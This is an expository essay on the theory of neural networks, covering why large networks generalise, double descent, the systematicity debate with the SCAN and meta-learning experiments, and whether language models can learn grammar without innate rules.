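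The Inception network had 33 weights for every training picture and could memorise the whole set, yet it classified most new pictures correctly. A larger version fitted 95.2% of randomly assigned labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels without regularisation, it classified 59.8% of new pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

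A bound that depends only on the type of network, the training procedure and the number of examples must give the same figure for the runs with true and random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network did 90 points worse on new pictures than on its training pictures, so any valid bound of this type must allow a gap of at least 90 points. Such a bound therefore cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels.

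The experiment also weakened the argument that local minima would prevent large networks from being trained. Gradient descent found weights that fitted meaningless labels almost perfectly, with unchanged settings and only a modest increase in training time. However, AlexNet did not achieve this fit when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

Large data sets also do not fully explain why large networks generalise. *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* reports tests of networks with hundreds of weights per training example on 116 much smaller data sets, and describes the networks as surprisingly resistant to overfitting.

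### Double descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues combined the textbook account and the newer results in a single curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). As a model gains weights, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predicted. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. They called the pattern double descent because the error falls twice.

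Two training examples are enough to produce the peak. Suppose the right answer always equals the first input. One example has inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 1. The other has inputs 1 and 1.1, but a measurement error has changed its answer from 1 to 1.2. A model that uses only the first input gets a weight of 1.1, the average of the two answers. A model that uses both inputs can fit both examples exactly, but only with weights of −1 and 2. For a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the right answer is 1, but the smaller model gives 1.1 and the larger one gives −1.

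Suppose the model has a third input, which is 1 in the first example, −1 in the second and 0 in the new case. Infinitely many sets of weights now fit both examples. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent starting from zero on a model of this kind finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Here those weights are about 0.52, 0.55 and −0.07, so the answer for the new case is 0.52. The error was 0.1 with one weight and 2 with two, and is 0.48 with three. It falls because the third input distinguishes the two examples, so the model no longer needs large weights of opposite sign to fit the measurement error. In this example the second descent ends above the first minimum, but in large networks it can end below it.

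Wilson and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) point out that related results had been in print since 1989, mostly in physics journals. Evidence that more weights could help was therefore available before Geman and colleagues published their dilemma. But it doesn't settle every question about variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the studies of double descent measured only the total error on new cases, which can fall while variance rises.

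### A loose bound is not a prediction of failure

None of these experiments refuted a theorem. A guarantee that the error is below 130% is compatible with an error of 14%. Wilson goes further and argues that learning theory already had the means to explain the results. He concedes that the VC dimension cannot do it, because it penalises a network for every labelling it could have produced. He recommends bounds that depend on the solution that training actually found:

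test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Before seeing the data, we give every possible trained network a share, with all the shares adding up to 1. P is the share we gave to the network that training found. A convenient rule gives larger shares to networks that compress into smaller files. A file of C bits then adds roughly 0.69 × C to the top of the fraction, however many weights the network has.

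With 50,000 examples again, the small Inception network, stored at 32 bits per weight, fills about 53 million bits, which makes the added term about 19 and the bound useless. If the trained network could be compressed to 8,000 bits, the term would be 0.24. But a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes will almost always need about 166,000 bits for the labels alone, which puts the term above 1. Unlike the VC bound, this bound can therefore be lower for a network that has learned than for one that has memorised. Wilson cites a proof of this kind which shows, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10.

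Wilson is right that the mathematics was always compatible with success, since the basic ideas date from the 1980s and 1990s, but nobody could have used them to predict it. The bound is informative only if the trained network compresses well, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend to compress better. He mentions one clue from experiments in which researchers picked weights at random until some fitted the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new cases as trained ones, which suggests that, among the weights that fit, those that generalise greatly outnumber those that don't.

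Geman and colleagues were partly right about built-in biases. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of a picture, beat plain networks with similar numbers of weights by 24 to 35 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But designers do not always have to build such a bias in. Convolutional networks are designed to respond the same way to an object wherever it appears in the picture, and Wilson reports that transformers can learn to do this even more consistently.

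## Can a neural network follow rules systematically?

A neural network can follow rules systematically after the right kind of training, at least in small artificial languages. The bounds in learning theory assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples, but people also understand combinations unlike any they have met. Someone who has just learned a verb "to dax" immediately knows what "dax twice" means. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued from such abilities that neural networks are a poor theory of the mind. They wanted to explain human thought, so a network's high score on a test does not refute them on its own.

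### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from systematicity, which links the ability to think that John loves Mary with the ability to think that Mary loves John. A tourist's command of a memorised phrase book is not systematic, because he may be able to ask for the station and nothing else. The argument has three premises:

1. Human thought is systematic.
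2. A symbolic system explains this, because its representations have parts and its operations depend on how those parts fit together.
3. A network either lacks such representations, and so cannot explain systematicity, or has them and merely implements a symbolic system.

They concluded that networks are no alternative to symbolic theories of the mind, and that at best they describe how the brain runs a symbolic system, much as a wiring diagram describes how a computer runs a program.

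The parts of a symbolic representation, called constituents, keep roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". "John loves Mary" has the same constituents in a different order, so a system that can build one sentence has what it needs to build the other. Similarly, a rule of reasoning that infers A from "A and B" depends only on the form of the sentence, so it applies whatever A and B are.

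Suppose a network has one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". Neither unit has parts, and deleting one wouldn't affect the other. Using separate units for John, Mary and loving doesn't solve the problem, since the same three units would switch on for both sentences. The network also needs a way to record who loves whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that people can wire networks to show rule-like behaviour and to produce almost any pattern of outputs from any pattern of inputs, though often only with a great many units. They also accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, so they were not claiming that networks were too weak. These concessions make their argument hard to test. *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the debate, calls the choice in the third premise a dilemma for connectionism.

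The argument from systematicity assumes only that people's abilities are not isolated from one another, which is easy to observe. An older argument for symbols relied on productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences, which nobody can demonstrate in a finite life. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that systematicity avoids this problem.

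### Tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a way to store who loves whom in a pattern of activity. His method, the tensor product, assigns one list of numbers to each role in a sentence and another to each thing that can fill a role. For example, John could be (1, 2), Mary (5, 1), the role of lover (1, 1), and the role of beloved (1, −1).

To put John (1, 2) in the role of lover (1, 1), we multiply each of his numbers by each number of the role, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Putting Mary (5, 1) in the role of beloved (1, −1) gives 5, −5, 1, −1. Adding the two results gives 6, −4, 3, 1, and four units with these activities represent "John loves Mary". The same steps for "Mary loves John" give 6, 4, 3, −1. If we had only added the lists for John and Mary, both sentences would have been (6, 3).

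We can also recover the parts. To find the lover in 6, −4, 3, 1, we add the first two numbers, and separately the last two, to get 2 and 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), which is John. If we subtract instead of adding, we get 10 and 2, and halving these gives (5, 1), which is Mary.

A network can even transform the sentence without separating it into its parts. A single layer with fixed weights can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by reversing the signs of the second and fourth activities. The same operation swaps the lover and the beloved for any pair of people, because it turns the list for each role into the list for the other.

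In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers showed that networks could learn operations of this kind. He trained one network to compress sentences into lists of numbers and another to convert the list for an active sentence into the list for the matching passive one. The second network did this without unpacking the lists into words, and it also handled sentences outside its training. Chalmers also objected that if the argument showed that no network can have compositional representations, it would rule out networks that implement a symbolic system, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that such networks are possible.

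Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in the same year. They said that in a symbolic system, the symbols for John and Mary are present whenever the sentence is, so they can affect what happens next. In the example above, the units hold 6, −4, 3 and 1, and neither John's list nor Mary's appears among them. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that absent constituents cannot cause anything. They added that Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be systematic. A designer could use the same method to build a network that represents one sentence and not the other, so the method does not explain why human minds can always represent both.

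The point about causes seems weak. The swap works because of how the four numbers were put together, whether or not the parts are separately present. The demand to explain why people are always systematic is harder to meet, and Chalmers's network does not meet it either.

### The SCAN commands

For three decades, experiments on the question gave mixed results. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the leading machine translation networks of the time on SCAN, a small language of commands that the network must translate into actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. The grammar combines 13 words into 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

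The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a command one word at a time and update a list of numbers as they go. A second recurrent network then produces the actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs on every test and trained each one five times. The table gives the average score of the best design.

| Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
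| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test shows that these networks didn't just memorise commands. One of them got about 93% right after training on 4% of the language. But random test commands closely resemble training commands, and scores collapsed when the test commands were less similar.

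The last row of the table is closest to the "dax" example. The network was trained on "jump", "walk", "walk twice" and many other commands, and then had to carry out "jump twice". The "turn left" test looks the same but is much easier, because the turning action also occurs in commands such as "walk left". The training data therefore showed how turning combines with other actions, whereas jumping occurred only in response to the single word "jump".

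Even the network that did well with "turn left" made odd mistakes. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly get the shorter one right.

Lake and Baroni conceded that their hardest test might be unfair, since the training gave no indication that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. They added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of these in training, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network learned to generalise gradually, not all at once as a rule would allow. They found the same weakness in a small test of English–French translation. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", the network could translate only one of eight other phrases with "daxy", though it got all eight right with "tired", a word it had seen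 in 80 constructions.

Later evidence was mixed. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that Lake and Baroni, with João Loula, criticised their own test and designed new ones in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). These used only familiar words in new combinations, such as "jump around right", and the recurrent networks still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better, but their errors followed no rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so success on it would prove little.

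Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks of the time could not extract systematic rules from their training data. Their finding was about certain networks trained in a certain way, and they did not present it as a limit on all networks. They suggested several remedies and later tried one of them.

### Breaking the commands into steps

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues got the first near-perfect results from a general-purpose language model on SCAN's test of longer commands by changing the prompt (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). They used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and did not train it on SCAN.

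The method has two stages. In the first, eight examples in the prompt show the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In the second stage, 14 more examples show how to translate commands into actions. The model translates the shortest command first, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next one. When it reaches "look around right thrice", it has already translated "look around right" and only has to repeat the result three times.

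With this method, the model got 99.7% of the longer commands right, compared with 16.7% with ordinary examples and 16.2% with examples that included intermediate reasoning but didn't break down the command. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) credits the improvement to chain of thought and least-to-most prompting together, but these figures show that the improvement came from breaking down the command. The paper concludes that compositional behaviour can emerge, at least in some cases, in a large model trained to predict the next word.

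The model did not discover the rules of SCAN on its own. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of the whole language, and their other examples showed how to break commands into parts. Lake and Baroni had put SCAN online years earlier, so the model's training data may also have included some of it, though its poor scores with ordinary prompts suggest that memory was not enough. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a network cannot apply known rules to new combinations.

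The model's 13 remaining mistakes were unlike those of a symbolic program. In one, it correctly worked out that "run around right" means four turns and runs, but then repeated the pair nine times for "thrice" instead of twelve. On a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, accuracy fell from 94% with four words to 74% with twelve. Most of the errors came from dropping or adding a letter. A program with the right rule would be equally accurate at both lengths.

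### A network that practises learning new words

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received some study examples and had to answer new queries. Because the meanings of words kept changing, it had to learn how to infer them. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In ordinary training, "jump" always means the same thing, so a network can do well without learning how to use a new word.

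The network had only about 1.4 million weights and no added symbolic machinery. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network and 25 people a grammar that had not appeared in any training episode. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

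People studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new queries. They gave the answer the rules require in 80.7% of cases, and the network did so in 82.4%. On queries with longer answers than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

Part of this similarity was built in. People's mistakes followed patterns, such as giving one circle for every word, and Lake and Baroni included the same kinds of mistakes in the training answers, at about the rates they had observed in people. The 82.4% also comes from choosing the network's answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got every query right, which is better evidence of systematic behaviour than the match with people.

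The method also solved SCAN's "jump" test. For this test, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of existing words from one episode to the next. Their transformer had an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for a transformer with ordinary training. On new words in COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, the method's error rate was 0.87%.

However, the network got every one of SCAN's longer commands wrong and failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning prepares a standard network for new kinds of query in episodes that resemble those in training, but not for episodes of a quite different kind. They had not tested the method on the full complexity of natural language, and they reported preliminary signs that GPT-4, then a leading language model, still had difficulty with systematicity.

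### Objections to the meta-learning result

Woydt and colleagues retested one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks and rejected the claim that it was systematic in the way people are. They first questioned how new the test grammars were. If we ignore the names of the words and look only at what the rules do, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The network might therefore have memorised combinations of rules and learned only to work out which word went with which rule.

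They also looked at the episodes on which the network did worst. In the three hardest, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries correctly. In one of these, the word for "twice" appeared in only one study example, together with the word for "thrice", and the answer was six circles. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could work out that the other word meant "twice", but the network often tripled instead. In another episode, it grouped words wrongly in a fairly regular way, but departed from that pattern for some combinations of colours.

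These are real departures from rule-following, but they don't show that the network is less systematic than people. Woydt and colleagues picked the three worst of 200 episodes and did not test people on them. People had made mistakes in about a fifth of their answers on the one grammar that Lake and Baroni gave them. Tests of one small network also can't establish the broader claim in the paper's subtitle, that there is still no human-like systematicity in neural networks. Woydt and colleagues acknowledge that language models trained to reason step by step have made important progress towards checking and correcting the rules they infer.

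In 2025, Elliot Murphy, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported failures in a much larger model, o3-mini-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released that January. According to their paper in the journal *Biolinguistics*, the model failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure and did not properly distinguish requests for ungrammatical sentences from requests for nonsensical ones. It also had trouble with sentences such as "More people have been to Berlin than I have", which sound fine but make no sensible comparison. The researchers took the results as support for Marcus's claim that deep learning has hit a wall.

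Sentences like the Berlin one fool many people at first, so mistakes on them are weak evidence of a difference from human language. Judging and explaining grammar is also a different skill from using it, and many fluent speakers do it badly. The results are evidence about a system from early 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Showing that the failures are current would require repeating the tests on models from late 2026.

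### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

All these experiments measured behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse the two. A network is behaviourally systematic if it gives the right answers for new combinations. It is representationally systematic if its internal states have reusable parts and its operations depend on how those parts fit together.

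A network's behaviour on a test is evidence about its representations only if the test can't be solved in an easier way than by following rules. Vegner and colleagues use three levels of systematicity that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences if every word is in a position where the learner has seen it before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a position where it has never seen it, which Hadley thought was closest to what people do. SCAN's random test probably requires only weak systematicity. The "jump" test is meant to measure strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses, but simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on it.

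Failures can also mislead. A later version of COGS removed irrelevant symbols from the logical formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning. The same models then did much better on new sentence structures, so the format of the answers, rather than the rules of the language, caused some of the original failures.

Studies of networks' internals have given mixed evidence. Some researchers have found patterns of activity, somewhat like Smolensky's roles, that large language models use to keep track of which things belong together. But those experiments used sentences in which the subject and object could not swap places, so they did not test systematicity. Other researchers have extracted components that carry out a task in one context and also work in another.

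There is also evidence that networks sometimes perform well without a consistent representation, or fail to use the one they have. Researchers trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it learned to predict the next turn very well. But the map they reconstructed from its behaviour contained impossible roads, and the transformer's routes often failed when they forced a detour. In another experiment, researchers could read the right variables from a transformer's internal activity, yet the network did not use them on new combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that received those variables directly.

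### Behaviour, implementation and necessity

Neural networks can behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument did not depend on denying this, since they accepted that someone could wire a network to follow rules. The more serious claim is that training could not produce such a network, and the "jump" results refute that too. It is still uncertain how far the ability extends. The meta-learning network failed on every longer SCAN command, and code-davinci-002 succeeded on them only after people had shown it how to break them into parts.

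Whether networks are systematic only by implementing symbols depends on what counts as implementing. If any representation with recoverable parts is symbolic, the tensor product is symbolic, and the third premise comes close to being true by definition. If the parts must be separately present and affect what happens next, as Fodor and McLaughlin required, the question is an empirical one about each network. Vegner and colleagues say that a network with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome the challenge, and in 2025 they still described this as a breakthrough that someone would have to make. Lake and Baroni did not settle the question, because they tested their network's behaviour but not its representations.

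Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that networks do not explain why systematicity is necessary has held up best. The meta-learning experiments support it by showing that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity. Transformers built from the same standard parts got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong on the "jump" test, depending on their training.

But a symbolic design doesn't guarantee systematicity either, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued. Suppose a program has the rule that a sentence consists of a lover, the word "loves" and a beloved. If it lists only John as a possible lover and only Mary as a possible beloved, it can produce "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Its representations have constituents and its operations depend on structure, yet it is not systematic. To rule out such programs, defenders of the symbolic theory must also assume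 that the same names can fill both places, and explain why this is true of human minds.

Lake and Baroni suggest that practice could partly explain why people are systematic. Children get better at learning words and combining them, and people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics or logic. Lake and Baroni admit that no child learns from a long series of artificial grammars, so their network is not a model of how people acquire the skill. If the idea is right, most people learn to be systematic, and a theory of the mind would have to explain why they learn it so reliably rather than why they must have it.

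## Can a network learn grammar without innate rules?

A neural network can learn to write grammatical English without innate rules if it is trained on enough text. Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn all the grammar a child knows from the amount of language a child hears. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about children, but it implies that a network without innate knowledge of grammar could not reliably learn grammar from the same evidence.

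### Two rules for asking a question

English turns "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that speakers form a question by moving the first "is" to the front, which is a rule about word order, or by moving the "is" of the main clause, which is a rule about structure. The rules give different results only when another clause comes before the main verb. From "The man who is tall is happy", the first rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" and the second gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

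Children settle on the rule about structure. Yang's *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* cites a 1987 experiment in which children older than about four and a half applied it consistently. Chomsky held that a person might never hear a sentence that decides between the rules, yet get such a question right the first time. If the evidence fits both rules and every child picks the same one, something in the child must favour it. Chomsky further concluded that this something is innate and specific to language.

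In 2002 the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected that nobody had shown the evidence was missing. They found examples in ordinary newspaper text that could decide between the rules, including "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The rule about word order would have moved the "am" in "I'm" instead of the "is".

Small children don't hear newspaper text, and a reply by Julie Legate and Charles Yang in the same year used transcripts of speech to children. Yang reports that they found the deciding questions make up less than 0.1% of that speech. A child who hears a million sentences could still hear several hundred such questions.

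Counting these questions may be the wrong test. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that a count can mislead in both directions. A learner might work out the rule from other sentences, for example by noticing that "the man who is tall" behaves as a unit wherever it occurs. Or it might hear a few deciding examples and treat them as noise. To find out what a body of speech can teach, researchers need to train a learner on it.

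### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem seemed to show that innate restrictions were necessary no matter what sentences children hear. In his model, a learner receives an endless series of sentences from some language, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses a grammar. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite number of sentences, its guess is correct and never changes again, whether or not the learner knows that it has finished.

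Suppose that every sentence consists of the word "a" repeated. The smallest language contains only "a", the next contains "a" and "aa", the next adds "aaa", and so on. Another language is infinite and contains every such sentence. An opponent chooses the order in which the learner sees the sentences. The opponent repeats "a" until the learner guesses the smallest language, which it eventually must because that language might be the right one. The opponent then repeats "aa" until the learner guesses the next language, then "aaa", and so on forever.

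Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears in the series, so the series is a fair sample by Gold's definition. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles. Any learner that can identify all the finite languages therefore fails on the infinite one. It follows that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The context-free languages, which linguists use as a rough model of syntax, are one such class.

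A positive example can never show that a guessed grammar allows too many strings. If someone also told the learner which strings are *not* sentences, it could go through a list of grammars and keep the first one that fits every example so far. Children get little explicit correction and often ignore it, so many linguists took the theorem as support for innate grammar.

Gold's theorem shows only that no learner can succeed on every language in such a class with every order of presentation, so something must restrict the languages or the examples. Gold suggested three possibilities, none of which has to be an innate rule of grammar: natural languages might form a narrower class, children might receive correction in ways nobody had recognised, or there might be limits on the order in which sentences occur.

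### Horning's result

In his 1969 doctoral thesis, James Horning removed the opponent and assumed that sentences arrive at random, with probabilities set by a probabilistic context-free grammar. His learner begins with a probability for each possible grammar. He proved that it can find the right grammar from positive examples alone, with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

This works because the absence of a sentence becomes evidence. Suppose the language containing only "a" and "aa" produces each half the time, while the infinite language produces "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. Each "aa" is twice as likely under the small language. After ten of them, and no sentence longer than two words, the odds have shifted towards the small language by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the infinite language is the right one, a quarter of all sentences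 have three or more words, so one will soon turn up and rule out the small language.

A language model is a statistical learner of this broad kind, since it learns how probable each continuation is. It also has an easier task than Gold's learner, because it can be useful without finding the exact grammar. But Horning's method searches through a list of grammars and would take far too long in practice. His proof does not show that gradient descent will succeed, or that a child hears enough sentences.

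### Three claims about learning without innate grammar

People have used the poverty of the stimulus to support claims of very different strength. The strongest is that no general-purpose learner can acquire grammar from any amount of text. A weaker claim is that no such learner can acquire it from the language a child is exposed to. A third is that human children do not in fact learn grammar with general-purpose abilities alone.

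Large language models produce fluent, grammatical English without having been given rules of syntax. This refutes the claim that no amount of text could teach a network grammar without innate rules, at least for the grammar that ordinary writing requires. But the models train on far more language than a child hears, so their success doesn't settle whether children could learn grammar without such rules. Lan and colleagues use an estimate that an American child hears about 11 million words a year. At that rate, it would take about 10,300 years to hear the 114 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) they give for GPT-3's training data.

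Researchers test the claim that a child's input isn't enough to learn grammar without innate rules by training networks on about as much language as a child receives. A network that learned grammar from this data would refute the claim. A failure would be weaker evidence for it, because another general-purpose learner might do better with the same data. Neither result would establish how children learn, since they might use innate knowledge even if they could learn grammar without it.

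### Training on a child's share of language

In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers on transcripts of speech to children. Both predicted such speech well, but on questions with two clauses their choices fitted a rule based on word order better than one based on grammatical structure. The transcripts held about 9 million words, which Lan and colleagues equate to ten months of listening, whereas the children who get these questions right are several years old.

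Yang used larger and more varied collections in PoSH-Bench, a set of training texts and tests built around the poverty of the stimulus. Estimates of how many words a child hears by the age of five range from 2 to 60 million. The training texts contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words, and about three-quarters of each of the three smaller ones is transcribed speech. Each test presents a pair of sentences, and a network passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives averages over three training runs of GPT-2-style transformers.

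| What the test covers | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | Will the woman who did open the letter reply? | Did the woman who open the letter will reply? | 59.2% | 58.5% |
| Clauses that block questions | What did she think that he likes? | What did she wonder whether he likes? | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| What "one" can stand for | Did you see another one? (a piece of pizza) | Did you see another one of pizza? | 47.1% | 56.9% |
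| "Himself" and "herself" | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 55.6% | 72.1% |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna go? | Who do you wanna go? | 64.0% | 90.3% |

On Chomsky's example, the networks did little better than chance, and training them on ten times as much text did not help. Yang also removed the deciding sentences from some of the training texts. Networks trained on 10 million words scored 59.5% on questions without those sentences in their training text and 59.2% with them. With 50 million words, the scores were 56.3% and 55.8%. The sentences that Pullum and Scholz looked for, and that Legate and Yang counted, therefore made almost no difference to these networks. Networks trained on Wikipedia did somewhat better on questions, but the highest score was only 64.1%.

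The other results are more favourable to general-purpose learning. Yang considers the networks' score on "himself" and "herself" after training on 10 million words comparable to that of children of about four. But children are close to perfect by six, while the networks still averaged only about 70% across all five tests after 100 million words, roughly twice what a child has heard by that age. Yang concludes that children's input is more informative than the traditional argument assumed, and that the networks use it less efficiently than children do.

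If the networks only lacked a preference for structure, giving them one should help. Yang first trained a network on strings of nested brackets, which have structure but no words, and then on the 10 million words. Its scores rose on three broader tests of grammar but fell on the PoSH-Bench questions. A bias that weakened attention to distant words early in training, to imitate a child's limited memory, also raised general scores but didn't help on the disputed constructions. These results count against those two biases, but another bias, specific to language or not, might do better.

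Results for grammar as a whole are more encouraging in BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train models on at most 10 or 100 million words. On BLiMP, a test covering many parts of English grammar, the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence in about 81% of pairs after training on the smaller set and 86% after the larger one. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. Entrants could go over the same text many times, which no child can do, until the organisers set a limit of ten passes in 2025.

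A high average can hide failures on the constructions that the stimulus argument is about. Yang cites a 2025 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn two of the restrictions on questions covered in the second row of the table. Children have information that text leaves out, such as intonation, gestures and the scene in front of them. A network with access to these might need fewer words.

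### Questions with missing words

Wh-movement, which forms questions and clauses with words such as "who" and "what", is a harder case. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is linked to a gap after "with", where a name such as "Mary" could otherwise go. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported that networks learned this link and many of the restrictions on it. They concluded that a general-purpose learner could acquire it from the available evidence.

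Lan and colleagues agreed about simple sentences but found failures on slightly more complex ones. They tested sentences such as "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which is grammatical, though hard to read. It has one gap after "to" and another after "annoy", and filling the second gap with "you" makes it ungrammatical. They also tested sentences such as "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", where both halves need a gap. They built thousands of examples of each type and checked whether seven models gave the gap a higher probability than a word that filled it.

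GPT-3 was right on 40.9% of the first type and 71.6% of the second. No other model got above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second. These scores are far below 50%, so most models usually rated the ungrammatical version as more likely. They may have predicted an object after "annoy". Lan and colleagues therefore used a more lenient test, which scored models only on whether "who" made a gap more likely than "that" did. GPT-3 and GPT-J, which had the largest training sets, did well on this test. Models trained on an amount of Wikipedia text equal to about eight years of listening did much worse.

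A failure like this could come from a poor learner or from poor data. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added 200 simple examples of the constructions to the Wikipedia text and retrained the transformer. On the lenient test, its score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for the first type and from 56.7% to 97.2% for the second. They took this as tentative evidence that the original text had too little information, as proponents of the stimulus argument claim.

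The result shows that the network could improve with better data, but what it learned is less clear. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences but shared their opening "I know who John" and endings such as "annoy soon", so the network could have improved partly by learning those phrases. When Lan and colleagues tested directly whether it gave the gap a higher probability in the first type, it was still right only 5.3% of the time. They retrained the network once and acknowledge that a better learner might have found evidence in the original text that this one missed.

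### Do language models learn impossible languages just as well?

In 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued in the *New York Times* that language models can learn too much, whereas most of the claimed a priori limits concern what networks cannot learn. They wrote that the models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way, for example because the position of "not" depends on the number of words in the sentence. If a model learns such languages as easily as English, it lacks whatever makes human languages the way they are, so its success with English would explain nothing about people.

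Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found only one experimental paper that the critics had cited for this claim, a 2020 study of recurrent networks. They tested the claim by training small GPT-2 transformers from scratch on altered versions of an English text collection, with five training runs for each version. Some versions shuffled the words, others reversed all or part of each sentence, and others put a marker for singular or plural four words after the verb instead of next to it.

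They compared the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The models learned unaltered English more efficiently than any shuffled version. The gaps were much smaller for the reversed sentences and minimal for the displaced markers. In a closer test, the models learned where to expect the markers sooner when the markers stood next to the verb.

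Some of these comparisons test the claim better than others. If every sentence is shuffled into a new random order, even a perfect predictor does worse, because five different words can come in 120 orders. A reversible change keeps the language equally predictable for a perfect predictor, so any difference in performance must come from the learner. For example, if "dogs bark" has a probability of one in a thousand, so does "bark dogs" in reversed English. Kallini and colleagues found a difference for reversible shuffles that used one fixed order for each sentence length, which is evidence against the claim that models learn all languages equally well.

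That preference need not resemble a human one. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages models find hard to learn are more complex or random, and that models learn several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. A rule that puts words in a different arbitrary order for each sentence length is indeed complicated. Kallini and colleagues themselves suggest that models prefer languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that their study had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules refer to constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. A rule that puts a marker right after the verb, for instance, does not refer to phrases.

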